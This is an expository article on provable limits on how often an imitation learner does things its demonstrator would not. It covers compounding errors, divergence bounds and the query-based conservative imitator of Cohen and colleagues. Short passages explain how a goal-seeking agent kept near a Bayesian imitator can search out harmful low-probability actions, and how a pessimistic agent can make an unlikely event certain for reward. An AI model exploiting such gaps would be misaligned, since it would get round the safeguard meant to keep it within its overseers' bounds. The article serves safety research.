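# Formal guarantees bounding how often an imitator does things its demonstrator would not

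## What it means to bound what an imitator does

Imitation learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying behaviour. The demonstrator is the person or policy being copied, and the imitator is the program that tries to choose actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrator. Engineers use imitation learning for robots and self-driving cars. The first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word of human text, is also imitation learning. Part of the method's appeal is safety, because if a careful person would never do some terrible thing, a faithful copy of that person should not do it either. But no copy learned from a finite record is exact, so it matters how much of the demonstrator's restraint the imitator learns, and whether anyone can prove how much.

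Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved such a bound for an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when its plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. Roughly, events that the demonstrator would very rarely cause stay unlikely when the imitator takes over. They did not prove that these events are at most some constant times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. The difference between the two statements is large and depends on exactly which quantity one bounds.

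### A sales representative and her copy

A sales representative at a software company writes to clients by email. At each time step she sends an email (her action) and then receives a client's answer (her observation). The history is the sequence of all emails and answers so far. Her policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible email after each history. She could not write this rule down, and it gives probabilities because she does not always respond to the same message in the same way. The environment is the rule that gives the probability of each possible answer, given the history and her latest email. Both rules can depend on the whole history, so an email from months ago may still affect how a client answers.

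The probability of a history is the product of the policy's probability for each email and the environment's probability for each client's reply. If an imitator takes over her inbox, only the policy's factors change. The clients' factors therefore cancel when we divide the imitator's probability of a history by hers, which is why the imitator can copy her without learning how clients behave.

An event is any set of histories. For example, "the representative sends the client list to a competitor within the year" is the set of all year-long histories in which that happens, and "the word Tuesday turns up in the first email" is also an event. Let Q(B) be the probability of an event B when the demonstrator picks every action, and P(B) its probability when the imitator is in charge. The guarantees discussed here are upper limits on P(B) that depend on Q(B). If the representative would leak the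 client list with probability 10⁻⁹, such a guarantee limits how likely the leak can be when the imitator is in charge.

### How small errors grow

Most statistical learning theory assumes that the cases a program sees in use come from the same distribution as the cases it learned from. This assumption fails for an imitator, because its own actions affect which cases it sees next. Suppose a curt email from the imitator annoys a client, who sends a reply angrier than anything in the representative's records, because the representative never let a conversation get that far. The imitator now has little relevant data, so its next email is more likely to be wrong than the last.

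Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the imitator picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator gets into, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the first mistake can come at any step, with probability about ε each time. After it, the imitator may be in unfamiliar situations and incur the full penalty of 1 at every remaining step. Each of the T possible first mistakes therefore adds at most εT to the expected penalty, so the total extra penalty is at most T²ε.

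The square reflects how mistakes can compound, and a more careful proof would not remove it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen about predicting a sequence one output at a time. The paper's formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a process in which each slip makes all later outputs wrong until a second slip makes them right again. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with an average of one if someone corrected the learner's output at every step.

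### Guarantees for environments that restart

The first remedy was to train the imitator in the situations its own actions lead to. Ross and Bagnell did this over many episodes, gradually shifting control from the demonstrator to the learned policy. Their guarantee has the form uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the imitator's own situations and u is the most a single wrong action can add to the later loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

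The proof compares a series of runs in which the imitator acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator acts for the rest, with t going from 0 to T. Neighbouring runs differ only in who picks one action. The two pick differently with probability ε on average, and a different action adds at most u to the loss. Summing over the T pairs of neighbouring runs bounds the total by uTε. If the demonstrator can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the total is of order Tε. If the mistake is irreversible (the client has left for good), u can be as large as T, and the total can again be of order T²ε.

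Ross and colleagues then gave a simpler training scheme, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The imitator acts, the demonstrator labels each situation that came up with the action he or she would have taken, and the imitator trains again on all the labeled situations collected so far. They treated each round as a move in an online learning problem and used no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. After on the order of uT rounds, up to logarithmic factors, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the loss of that best fixed policy. In the simplest version, the demonstrator only labels situations after the first round and never takes control, so the imitator can steer off the road before it is corrected. This is acceptable in a racing game, which was one of their tests.

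Plain behaviour cloning fits a policy to a fixed set of recordings. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) revised the usual view, held for over a decade, that this method suffers from a quadratic penalty that only interaction can remove. The revision concerns training with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's actual action. Added up over an episode, these losses equal the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the whole sequence of actions. Minimising them is maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution over complete histories, so the training objective already accounts for compounding errors.

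The guarantee uses the squared Hellinger distance D², which is the sum, over all histories, of the squared difference between the square roots of each history's probabilities under the imitator and the demonstrator. If the imitator chooses among N policies, one of them the demonstrator's, and has n recorded episodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ, D² is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n. Episode length does not appear in this bound. If the total reward of an episode ranges up to R, the imitator's shortfall is of order RD for small D, or RD² when the demonstrator is deterministic. This is consistent with the T²ε bound, which is still the best possible when starting from an error rate per step. But it does mean that, when the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, interacting with the demonstrator helps much less in the worst case than people had thought.

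Later work has mostly studied what happens when a condition fails. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped the assumption that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. The best candidate may then be within a squared distance of ε² from the demonstrator, while training with the logarithmic loss returns one whose squared distance is of order ε² times the episode length. At ε² = 0.001, the guarantee can become meaningless within a few thousand steps. They also showed that no method that sums a loss step by step can avoid this growth, and that a statistical method that does avoid it exists but is impractical to compute. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) are consistent with these results. On simulated movement tasks, cloning with a misspecified imitator got worse as the horizon grew, whereas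 earlier experiments with a well-specified imitator on similar tasks had found little such effect.

Errors are even harder to bound when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which the physical system damps every disturbance by itself. Even so, if a smooth, deterministic imitator learns from recordings alone, its errors when acting exceed its errors on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The data are consistent with two possible systems, and a policy that copies the demonstrator well enough on the recordings destabilises one of them. In the paper's simulation, doing nothing or acting at random ended up better than every learned policy. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that randomise in richer ways, can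 avoid this failure in these particular problems.

In the newest result, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), noise replaces the demonstrator's action at each step with probability η, and the imitator has to do as well as the demonstrator would have done without the noise. If the imitator learns only from recordings, the number of episodes it needs must grow exponentially with the horizon once η passes roughly one over the horizon. Long episodes without noise are rare; at 20% noise, only about one in a thousand gets through 31 steps cleanly. If the imitator can instead ask the noisy demonstrator about situations that the imitator has reached itself, and the noise distribution is known, a number of rounds that grows with the square of the horizon is enough. This is a good argument for interaction, but the aim is different from copying a demonstrator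 exactly, occasional slips included.

### What an average leaves out

Two features of the classical guarantees matter for the client list. The first is that they assume the imitator can restart. Cohen and colleagues compare a driving program that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. A sales representative can meet a client for the first time only once, and a simulation good enough to rehearse on would have to anticipate what real clients need.

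The other is that they limit the expected value of a cost that has a maximum. Suppose one imitator raises the chance of a mishap from 1% to 2%, while another raises the chance of a leak from 10⁻⁹ to 1%. If both events have the maximum cost, the expected cost rises by about one hundredth of that maximum in each case. Cohen and colleagues argue that the second change should alarm us far more. People put up with one-in-ten misfortunes, but they arrange their affairs so that most devastating ones stay under 1%. A demonstrator who keeps the probability of an event down to one in a billion may have a very good reason, and one who keeps it at zero may have an arbitrarily strong reason.

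Raising the ceiling R so that the leak counts for more than an ordinary blunder also weakens the guarantee, which is proportional to R. If the leak is assigned a loss of ten million and an ordinary blunder a loss of 1, R is ten million, and the guarantee cannot rule out even one blunder's worth of extra loss until the distance between imitator and demonstrator falls below roughly one in ten million. This approach also requires someone to anticipate the leak and assign it a loss.

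Rarity is poor evidence that an event is terrible. Almost any particular hundred-word email is a one-in-a-billion event, and nearly all such emails are harmless. But the argument from rarity depends only on terrible events being rare under a careful demonstrator, which is much easier to believe. A guarantee for every rare event then covers the disasters without anyone having to list them, though it also keeps the probability of many harmless novelties low.

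### Three kinds of bound on one event

An additive bound limits the difference P(B) − Q(B). The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all events, so a distance of 0.01 means no event is more than one percentage point more likely under the imitator than under the demonstrator. The imitator could therefore cause the leak with probability 10⁻⁹ + 0.01, or about 1%, which is about ten million times the demonstrator's probability.

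Hellinger guarantees behave much the same way when the event is rare. The distance between two distributions cannot grow when we record only whether B occurred in each history, so √P(B) is at most √Q(B) + D. At D² = 0.01, the leak may again have a probability of about 1%. With a million candidate policies and δ = 1%, the cloning guarantee of Foster and colleagues bounds D² by about 37/n, so about 3,700 recorded episodes are enough to reach 0.01. Lowering the limit on the leak to around 10⁻⁸ takes billions of episodes.

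A multiplicative bound requires P(B) to be at most c times Q(B). With c = 10, the leak can have a probability of at most 10⁻⁸, and the imitator never does anything that the demonstrator never does. The bound is demanding because, to hold for every event, it must hold for every history, including each odd email. It is also lax in one respect, since with c = 10 the imitator may always do something that the demonstrator does one time in ten.

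A KL bound limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) ln( P(h)/Q(h) ), summed over all histories h.

This quantity is the average logarithm of the ratio between a history's probability under the imitator and its probability under the demonstrator, where the histories come from running the imitator. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

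Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, show how to get from this average to a single event. Write p for P(B) and q for Q(B). Like the Hellinger distance, the KL divergence cannot grow when one keeps only the fact of whether B occurred. With two outcomes left, the sum has two terms:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ KL(P‖Q).

Splitting the logarithms turns the left side into p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), plus p ln(1/q), plus (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)). The first of these expressions is never below −ln 2, the value it takes at p = ½, and the last is never negative. So p ln(1/q) − ln 2 is at most KL(P‖Q), which rearranges to

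p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

For the leak, ln(1/q) is 20.7. A divergence of 1 nat therefore gives p ≤ 1.69/20.7, or about 8%.

The short formula is a little loose because the derivation uses the lower bound of −0.69 for p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is about −0.22 near the answer. Solving the two-outcome inequality numerically gives 5.9%. This is the best bound the divergence alone can give, because an imitator can leak with probability 5.9% and have a divergence of exactly 1 nat if it keeps the demonstrator's relative probabilities among histories with a leak and among those without.

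The 6% limit is higher than the 1% from total variation because 1 nat is a generous allowance. A divergence of 0.0002 nats keeps the total variation within 0.01, by Pinsker's inequality, and limits the leak's probability to about 2 in 100,000. A KL bound tightens only slightly when the demonstrator is more cautious. If the representative's probability of leaking were a billion times smaller, at 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹, the limit at 1 nat would fall only from 5.9% to 2.7%. To match the factor of 10 when the representative's probability is 10⁻⁹, the divergence would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

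### Why the order of the two distributions matters

A KL divergence is an average taken over the first of its two distributions. If the imitator comes first, the divergence is infinite whenever the imitator might produce even one history that the demonstrator never would. If the demonstrator comes first, that history has weight zero and is penalized only indirectly, because any probability the imitator gives it is taken from the things the demonstrator does do. Suppose that the demonstrator never leaks the list and that the imitator, otherwise identical, leaks it with probability p. Then KL(Q‖P) is −ln(1 − p), which is only 0.01 nats for a 1% chance of a leak. A limit of 1 nat on this divergence allows a leak probability of up to 63%.

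These are the highest probabilities that each guarantee allows under the imitator, for events that the demonstrator causes more or less often:

| Guarantee | Demonstrator: 10% | Demonstrator: 10⁻⁹ | Demonstrator: never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of at most 0.01 | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Factor of at most 10 | 100% | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| KL of at most 1 nat, imitator first | 69% | 5.9% | 0 |
| KL of at most 1 nat, demonstrator first | 76% | 63% | 63% |

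Unfortunately, ordinary training supplies the bottom row. The logarithmic loss averages over the demonstrator's data, so minimising it reduces the divergence that has the demonstrator as its first argument. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, stress that this holds even for an ideal learner, the Bayesian imitator.

A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each, the weights adding up to 1. After every action it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, rescales the weights, and uses them to average the models' probabilities for the next one. Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator, assuming that the list contains it, which is the assumption of realizability. If the imitator goes on updating on its own actions as it would on the demonstrator's,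 its probability for a whole history is the weighted sum of the models' probabilities. One term of that sum is w times the demonstrator's own probability, and no term is negative. So for every history h,

P(h) ≥ w Q(h).

So whatever the demonstrator does, the imitator does at least w times as often. KL(Q‖P) is also at most ln(1/w), however many steps the two run for. For w = 1%, that is 4.6 nats in total. This is a strong result for a learner that starts out ignorant, and it explains much of the appeal of Bayesian prediction.

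The inequality is nearly worthless as a limit on harm. It only requires the imitator to avoid an event B with probability at least w(1 − Q(B)), so P(B) may be as large as 1 − w(1 − Q(B)). For the leak, with w = 1%, that is 99%. Demonstrations help because the true model's posterior weight then replaces w. But even a posterior weight of 99% only limits the probability of the leak to 1%, which is again an additive bound.

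More data of the same sort will not always push the remaining weight towards zero either. A model might match the representative exactly until a client first writes in Finnish, and then send out the client list. A million emails in English would leave the ratio between its weight and the true model's unchanged. Cohen and colleagues argue that in new situations generally, an open-minded imitator has to give some probability to actions that the demonstrator would in fact never take, because nothing in its data excludes them. They add that a program that optimises for a goal while staying close to such an imitator can search for those actions. The problem comes from averaging over models. The conservative imitator in the 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues instead gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives it, so one bad model among them can no longer make an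 action more likely.

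## How the conservative imitator acts and when it asks

At every step, Cohen and colleagues' imitator selects a top set of models by their current weights. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action with whatever probability is left.

### Learning only from the demonstrator's choices

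The conservative imitator starts with a finite or countably infinite list of weighted demonstrator models. It updates the weights as the Bayesian imitator does, but only when it queries the sales representative and she writes the email herself.

The restriction matters because the imitator's own emails contain no information about her. Suppose two models have equal weight, and she always signs off with "Regards" in one and "Best wishes" in the other. An imitator that averaged the two and learned from its own emails would choose its first sign-off at random, with even odds. From then on it would be certain that she uses the one it chose.

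The demonstrator's own choices are better evidence, but a single choice is rarely conclusive. Even the true model will sometimes assign a low probability to what she does, which lowers its weight for a while. The imitator therefore cannot permanently discard a model after one bad prediction. It needs a threshold on the weights that lets a model drop out and return later.

### The top set

The imitator ranks the models by current weight, heaviest first. The model at rank n belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the total weight of the models from rank 1 to rank n:

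wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

With four models and α = 0.05, the calculation goes like this:

| Rank | Weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total | In the top set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | yes |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.09 | yes |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | no |

The weights fall and the running total rises down the ranking, so the ratio shrinks. Once one model fails the test, all the models below it fail too. Lowering α to 0.01 would include the fourth model, and raising it to 0.1 would exclude the third.

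Any model with a weight of at least α is always in the top set, because the running total never exceeds 1. The set can hold at most 1/α models, or 20 at α = 0.05. This is because the model at rank n is the lightest of the first n, so it has at most 1/n of their total weight and can pass only if 1/n is at least α. If a million models all had the same weight, the imitator would keep 20 of them, chosen by its tie-breaking rule, and would probably leave out the true one. So α has to be smaller than the weight of the true model.

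### One decision

Suppose the top set contains the true model and one rival, and three emails are possible. Action a proposes a phone call, action b sends the price list, and action c sends the client list. The true model gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0, while the rival gives them 0.1, 0 and 0.9.

The lowest probabilities are 0.1 for a, 0 for b and 0 for c. The imitator proposes a call by itself with probability 0.1 and never chooses either of the other emails by itself. The remaining 0.9 is the query probability θ. At a query, the representative chooses as she always would:

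| Action | Demonstrator alone | Imitator chooses it | Demonstrator chooses it at a query | Total with the imitator in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: propose a call | 10% | 10% | 0.9 × 10% = 9% | 19% |
| b: send the price list | 90% | 0 | 0.9 × 90% = 81% | 81% |
| c: send the client list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Bayesian imitator with equal weights on the two models would send out the client list 45% of the time. The conservative imitator never does, because one model in the top set gives that email a probability of zero. But with the conservative imitator, calls are proposed almost twice as often as they would be by the representative alone, because the imitator may propose one itself, and when it queries her instead, she may propose one.

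The surplus would vanish if the demonstrator answered each query by choosing actions in proportion to her own probabilities minus the imitator's, which in this case means always sending the price list. But she would need to know her own probabilities to do that, and she cannot write her policy down. Dropping the queries and scaling the lowest probabilities up until they add to 1 would be much worse, because the imitator would then propose a call every time.

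The same reasoning limits the surplus for any action. Let p be the demonstrator's probability of taking it. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator chooses the action by itself with probability at most p, and querying adds θp, so the total is at most (1 + θ)p. The phone call reaches this limit, at 1.9 × 10% = 19%. The limit applies to a single step. Over a long history the factors multiply, and the bound on whole events has to account for this.

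Cohen (2021), in the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, describes the idea as asking for help when plausible models disagree about probabilities. The models can agree on the probabilities even when the next action is uncertain. Suppose every model in the top set predicts that the representative will choose between two greetings by a fair coin toss. The lowest probability any model gives each greeting is then 0.5. These sum to 1, which leaves no probability for asking, so the imitator picks a greeting at random itself. With two models in the top set, the probability of asking, θ, is the total variation distance between their predictions for the next action. Adding a third model can raise θ or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

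Earlier work had already tried handing over control when models disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Menda and colleagues, which found that deferring to the demonstrator when an ensemble of learned policies disagreed enough made an imitator more robust. Those experiments, like the rest of the earlier work, used environments that restart. Hoque and colleagues changed a related method to group queries into runs, since a person may find it easier to take over for a while than to answer single questions at odd moments. The conservative imitator instead decides at random at each step whether to ask, so the representative has to be on call all the time.

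### Keeping the true model in the top set

Suppose the true model has dropped out of the top set and only the rival is left. The lowest probabilities are then the rival's own, which add up to 1, so θ is zero and the imitator never asks. It sends out the client list 90% of the time. The weights change only when it asks, so the true model never gets back in. So it isn't enough for the true model to be in the top set most of the time.

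Cohen and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true demonstrator model is in the top set at every step, where w is that model's prior weight. With w = 1% and α = 10⁻⁵, the chance that it ever drops out is at most one in a thousand.

The proof tracks a single quantity, z, which is 1 divided by the current weight of the true model. z starts at 1/w and rises when the true model loses weight. The proof doesn't add up limits on the chance of failure at each step, because over an unlimited number of steps that sum might grow without bound.

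When the imitator acts by itself, z does not move. At a query, the demonstrator chooses action a with probability p(a). Let m(a) be the average of all the models' probabilities for a, weighted by their current weights. Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's weight by p(a)/m(a), so it multiplies z by m(a)/p(a). The expected new value of z is

Σ p(a) × z × m(a)/p(a) = z × Σ m(a) ≤ z,

where the sums run over the actions that the demonstrator might take. The p(a) cancel, and the m(a) add up to at most 1. So z does not rise on average, whatever the other models are like. A quantity with this property is a supermartingale.

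Because z is also never negative, a standard inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches a high level. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), an earlier paper that uses the same argument, explains the inequality through trading. In this analogy, z is the price of a share that someone buys at 1/w and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 1/α. If the chance of reaching 1/α were greater than α/w, the expected proceeds would exceed the purchase price, which is impossible when the price does not rise on average. As long as z stays below 1/α, the true model's weight is above α, which is enough to keep it in the top set.

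An example with two equally weighted models and two possible emails shows both the protection and the failure. The same choice comes up repeatedly. The true model gives the emails probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the rival gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At the first query, the representative sends the usual email nine times out of ten, which raises the true model's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers z from 2 to 1.11. One time in ten she sends the unusual email, which lowers the weight to 0.1 and raises z to 10. The average of z over these two outcomes is still 2.

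With α = 0.05, a model drops out once the emails favouring its rival outnumber those favouring it by two, because its weight is then 1/82. The true model drops out before its rival with probability 1/82, or about 1.2%, compared with the theorem's limit of 10%. If the true model does drop out, the imitator sends the unusual email nine times out of ten from then on. With α = 0.001, the margin must be four emails. This reduces the chance of losing the true model to about 0.015%, but raises the average number of queries before a model drops out from 2.4 to 5.

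A smaller α makes the imitator safer but also makes it query the demonstrator more often. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. But nobody knows w, since knowing it would mean knowing which model is the right one. The programmers have to estimate it, and they get no warning if their estimate is too high. The theorem gives no guarantee if α is above w.

### The pessimistic agent

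The idea of taking the worst case over a set of leading models comes from the same 2020 paper by Cohen and Hutter. Their pessimistic agent is a reinforcement learner, so it chooses actions to collect reward. Its main models describe the world, and each gives the probability of every observation and reward after each history. The agent takes models from the top of the ranking until they cover more than a fraction β of the total weight. With the four weights from the table above and β = 0.95, it would keep the same first three. It then finds the lowest expected reward that any kept model gives for each plan, and follows the plan whose lowest value is highest.

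Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so it has a mentor who can act in its place. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would collect if both were right. The mentor acts if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. This agent defers when the mentor might do better, whereas the conservative imitator asks for help when its models make different predictions about what the demonstrator would do.

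The agent's main safety guarantee covers events that have never happened. Suppose the agent earns reward from software sales and nobody has yet leaked the client list. If its model class is rich enough, it contains a model that matches the real world exactly until the first leak and gives zero reward forever after. Until a leak happens, this model and the true one predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If β is close enough to 1, the model stays in the set, and any plan that begins with a leak has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that it ever causes the first leak by itself is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is now the prior weight of the true world model and c is the fixed ratio.

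According to a forum post of the same title by Cohen (2020), the designers need to know only an upper limit on how hard it is to compute whether a bad outcome, such as a leak, has occurred. They do not have to define the outcome itself. More complicated outcomes require a β closer to 1. Cohen adds that the agent takes far too much computation to run, and that at a safe level of pessimism it might never become much better than a human.

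But the pessimistic agent does not behave like its mentor, however high β is. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether it would, and found a counterexample. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns ½. In the long run, the agent's share of heads stays above one half. Suppose an observer is trying to tell whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% certain of the bias. If the agent chooses instead, the observer is sure to become that certain.

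This doesn't contradict the guarantee about first occurrences, since the mentor may make the final toss that convinces the observer. But a guarantee against causing unprecedented events still allows an agent to turn an event that was unlikely under the mentor into a certainty. The agent does so here because heads gives a higher reward. The conservative imitator has no reward to pursue, so it gives up the chance of doing better than its demonstrator, but it can keep rare events rare as well as avoid new ones, and it needs no model of the clients.

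### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation. The demonstrator works for an expensive travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. When a client asks for a recommendation, she answers four yes-or-no questions for a colleague, who then finds the restaurant. The questions are whether it should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialities, and look good on Instagram. For each client and question, she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Each of these twelve probabilities can take three values, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible demonstrator models, including hers.

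Each client also keeps track of the recommendations. The client has four probabilities in mind, which the demonstrator always guesses correctly, and quits once some other set explains all the recommendations so far more than 100 times better than the right one does. If the client always wants a feature, a single "no" for that feature is enough to make the client quit.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator needed 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client quit in any of them. The imitator queried on about 1.5% of steps, but this slightly understates its reliance on the demonstrator, because at most steps no client makes a request and all the models predict no action. The demonstrator still handled about 4% of actual requests.

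Twenty runs without a loss are not strong evidence by themselves, because at the 95% level they are compatible with a chance of up to 14% per run that some client leaves. The theory gives better grounds for confidence here. If all the models start with equal weight, α/w is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the true model almost certainly never leaves the top set. While it is there, the imitator can never say no to a feature that a client always wants, because the true model gives that answer a probability of zero. A client could still leave over skewed proportions, and the imitator does skew them slightly.

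The simulation was also an easy test. The true model was on the list by design, the four answers were independent of each other, and the demonstrator's actions didn't depend on earlier events. The simulation shows the mechanism working under the theorem's assumptions but doesn't test what happens when they fail.

The paper prints the imitator's weights at step 1,000 of one run, which show the effect of the threshold. The weights imply that the demonstrator had by then handled 44 requests from client 2. She had asked for a Michelin star and a photogenic setting all 44 times, for vegetarian dishes 31 times and for local specialities 11 times. Every yes doubles the weight of the value 2/3 relative to 1/3, and every no halves it. For vegetarian dishes, 31 yeses and 13 noes favour 2/3 by a factor of 2¹⁸. For the Michelin star, 44 yeses favour the value 1 over 2/3 by a factor of (3/2)⁴⁴, or about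 2²⁵·⁷.

The threshold of 10⁻¹⁴ is about 2⁻⁴⁶·⁵, so many wrong models were still in the top set. These are five of the models there, with the probability that each gives to one particular answer for client 2, namely no vegetarian dishes, a star, no local specialities and a photogenic setting:

| Probabilities of yes for the four questions | Weight relative to the true model | Probability of this answer |
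|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1 | 2⁻²² | 11.1% |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1 | 2⁻²⁵·⁷ | 14.8% |
| 2/3, 1, 1/3, 1 (true model) | 1 | 22.2% |
| 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1 | 2⁻⁴³·⁷ | 29.6% |
| 1/3, 1, 1/3, 1 | 2⁻¹⁸ | 44.4% |

(In the published table, the model with 14.8% has 1/3 as its second value. This is a misprint, since that value would give 7.4% and put the model far below the threshold.)

The imitator gives this answer by itself with probability 11.1%, the lowest of the models' probabilities and half the true one. The model that gives this probability is about four million times less likely than the true model. A model with both the second and third values wrong, at 2/3 each, would have lowered the probability to 7.4%, but it had just dropped out, with a relative weight of 2⁻⁴⁷·⁷.

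Repeating the calculation for all of client 2's possible answers gives lowest probabilities that add up to 37%. So after 44 consultations about this client, the imitator was still passing 63% of the requests to the demonstrator. Including the requests she answers, the answer in the table would come up 25.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% if she handled every request.

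## How often the imitator must ask

An imitator that passed every request to the sales representative would copy her perfectly and save her no time. The guarantees for the conservative imitator are therefore only interesting if its queries become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that they do. Let θ be the query probability at each step, w the prior weight of the true demonstrator model and |A| the number of possible actions. Then the expected value of θ³, summed over all time, is at most

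s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Since s is finite, the query probability must approach zero. The bound also limits how many steps can have a high query probability. Each step with θ at 10% or more adds at least 0.001 to the sum, so there can be at most 1,000 × s such steps on average.

### Why the bound is on the cube

Suppose two emails are possible, and the top set contains only the true model and one rival. The true model gives each email a probability of ½, and the rival gives them ½ + d and ½ − d. The imitator then queries with probability d. The representative's answer is weak evidence about which model is right, shifting the logarithm of the ratio between their weights by only about 2d² nats on average. The expected evidence from one step is therefore about d × 2d², or 2d³. Once enough evidence builds up, the rival drops out and the disagreement ends. This keeps the sum of the cubed query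 probabilities finite, but the sum of the query probabilities themselves may still be infinite.

Queries can continue forever if the two models' predictions gradually converge. If d is 1/(4√t) at step t, the imitator will have queried about 50 times by step 10,000 and about 500 times by step one million, and the total grows without limit. Yet all the answers it ever receives will together provide less than 0.1 nats of evidence on average, so the rival will almost certainly stay in the top set. Queries become rarer as the predictions converge, but the imitator never finds out which model is right.

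In general, Theorem 1 limits the expected number of queries in the first t steps to the cube root of s × t². As a share of those steps, this is the cube root of s/t, so the limit rules nothing out until t exceeds s.

### From averages of models to single models

The proof starts with a simpler learner, which predicts a sequence and sees every outcome. At each step, it keeps the n models with the highest current weights and averages their predictions in proportion to those weights. Theorem 10 shows that the expected sum of this learner's squared errors over all time is at most 6/w + 3.

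An average over all the models would have a much smaller total error, of order ln(1/w). The larger total comes from choosing the n models afresh after every outcome. For any history, multiply each model's prior weight by the probability it gave to the history, and let R be the sum of the n largest products. If the n models never changed, the values of R for all possible next outcomes would add up to the old R. But the learner picks the best n separately for each outcome, so the new values can add up to more. Over all steps and histories, these excesses total at most 1, because R is never larger than the same sum over all the models, which is a probability. But the learner's error depends on each excess relative to R, and R can be as small as w times the true probability of the history. So the proof only bounds the expected total of these relative excesses by 1/w.

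Theorem 6 applies this to single models. The average of the top n models differs from the average of the top n − 1 only by including the model at rank n. If both averages are close to the truth, and this model has at least a share α of the weight in the larger one, then the model must also be close to the truth. The total squared error at each rank is at most α⁻²(24/w + 12). At most 1/α models pass the threshold at any step, so summing over their ranks gives α⁻³(24/w + 12). The lowest probability for each outcome comes from one of these models, so the same limit applies to it. The factor |A| comes from adding up the shortfalls over all actions before squaring.

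For the conservative imitator, that total shortfall is θ, so a limit on squared errors also limits θ². But the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only with probability θ, so the limit applies to θ³ instead.

Theorem 1 holds whether or not the true model stays in the top set. If the true model drops out, the imitator may stop asking, so a low query rate is not evidence of accurate imitation. If the true model stays, the imitator's own probability for each action is at most the demonstrator's, and the differences add up to θ. It follows that, given that the true model never leaves the top set, the expected sum of the cubed total differences is at most s/(1 − α/w) (Theorem 3), so the imitator's own probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.

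### The bound and the restaurant simulation

The travel-agency simulation had 17 possible actions, α = 10⁻¹⁴ and a prior weight of 1/531,441 for every model, which gives s ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem therefore does not rule out a query at every step for the first 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. In the simulation, the imitator made about 487 queries in 32,768 steps.

Most of the gap comes from the factor α⁻³. For instance, the proof allows for 10¹⁴ models in the top set, but the simulation has just 531,441. Using the smaller number would reduce s only to about 10⁴².

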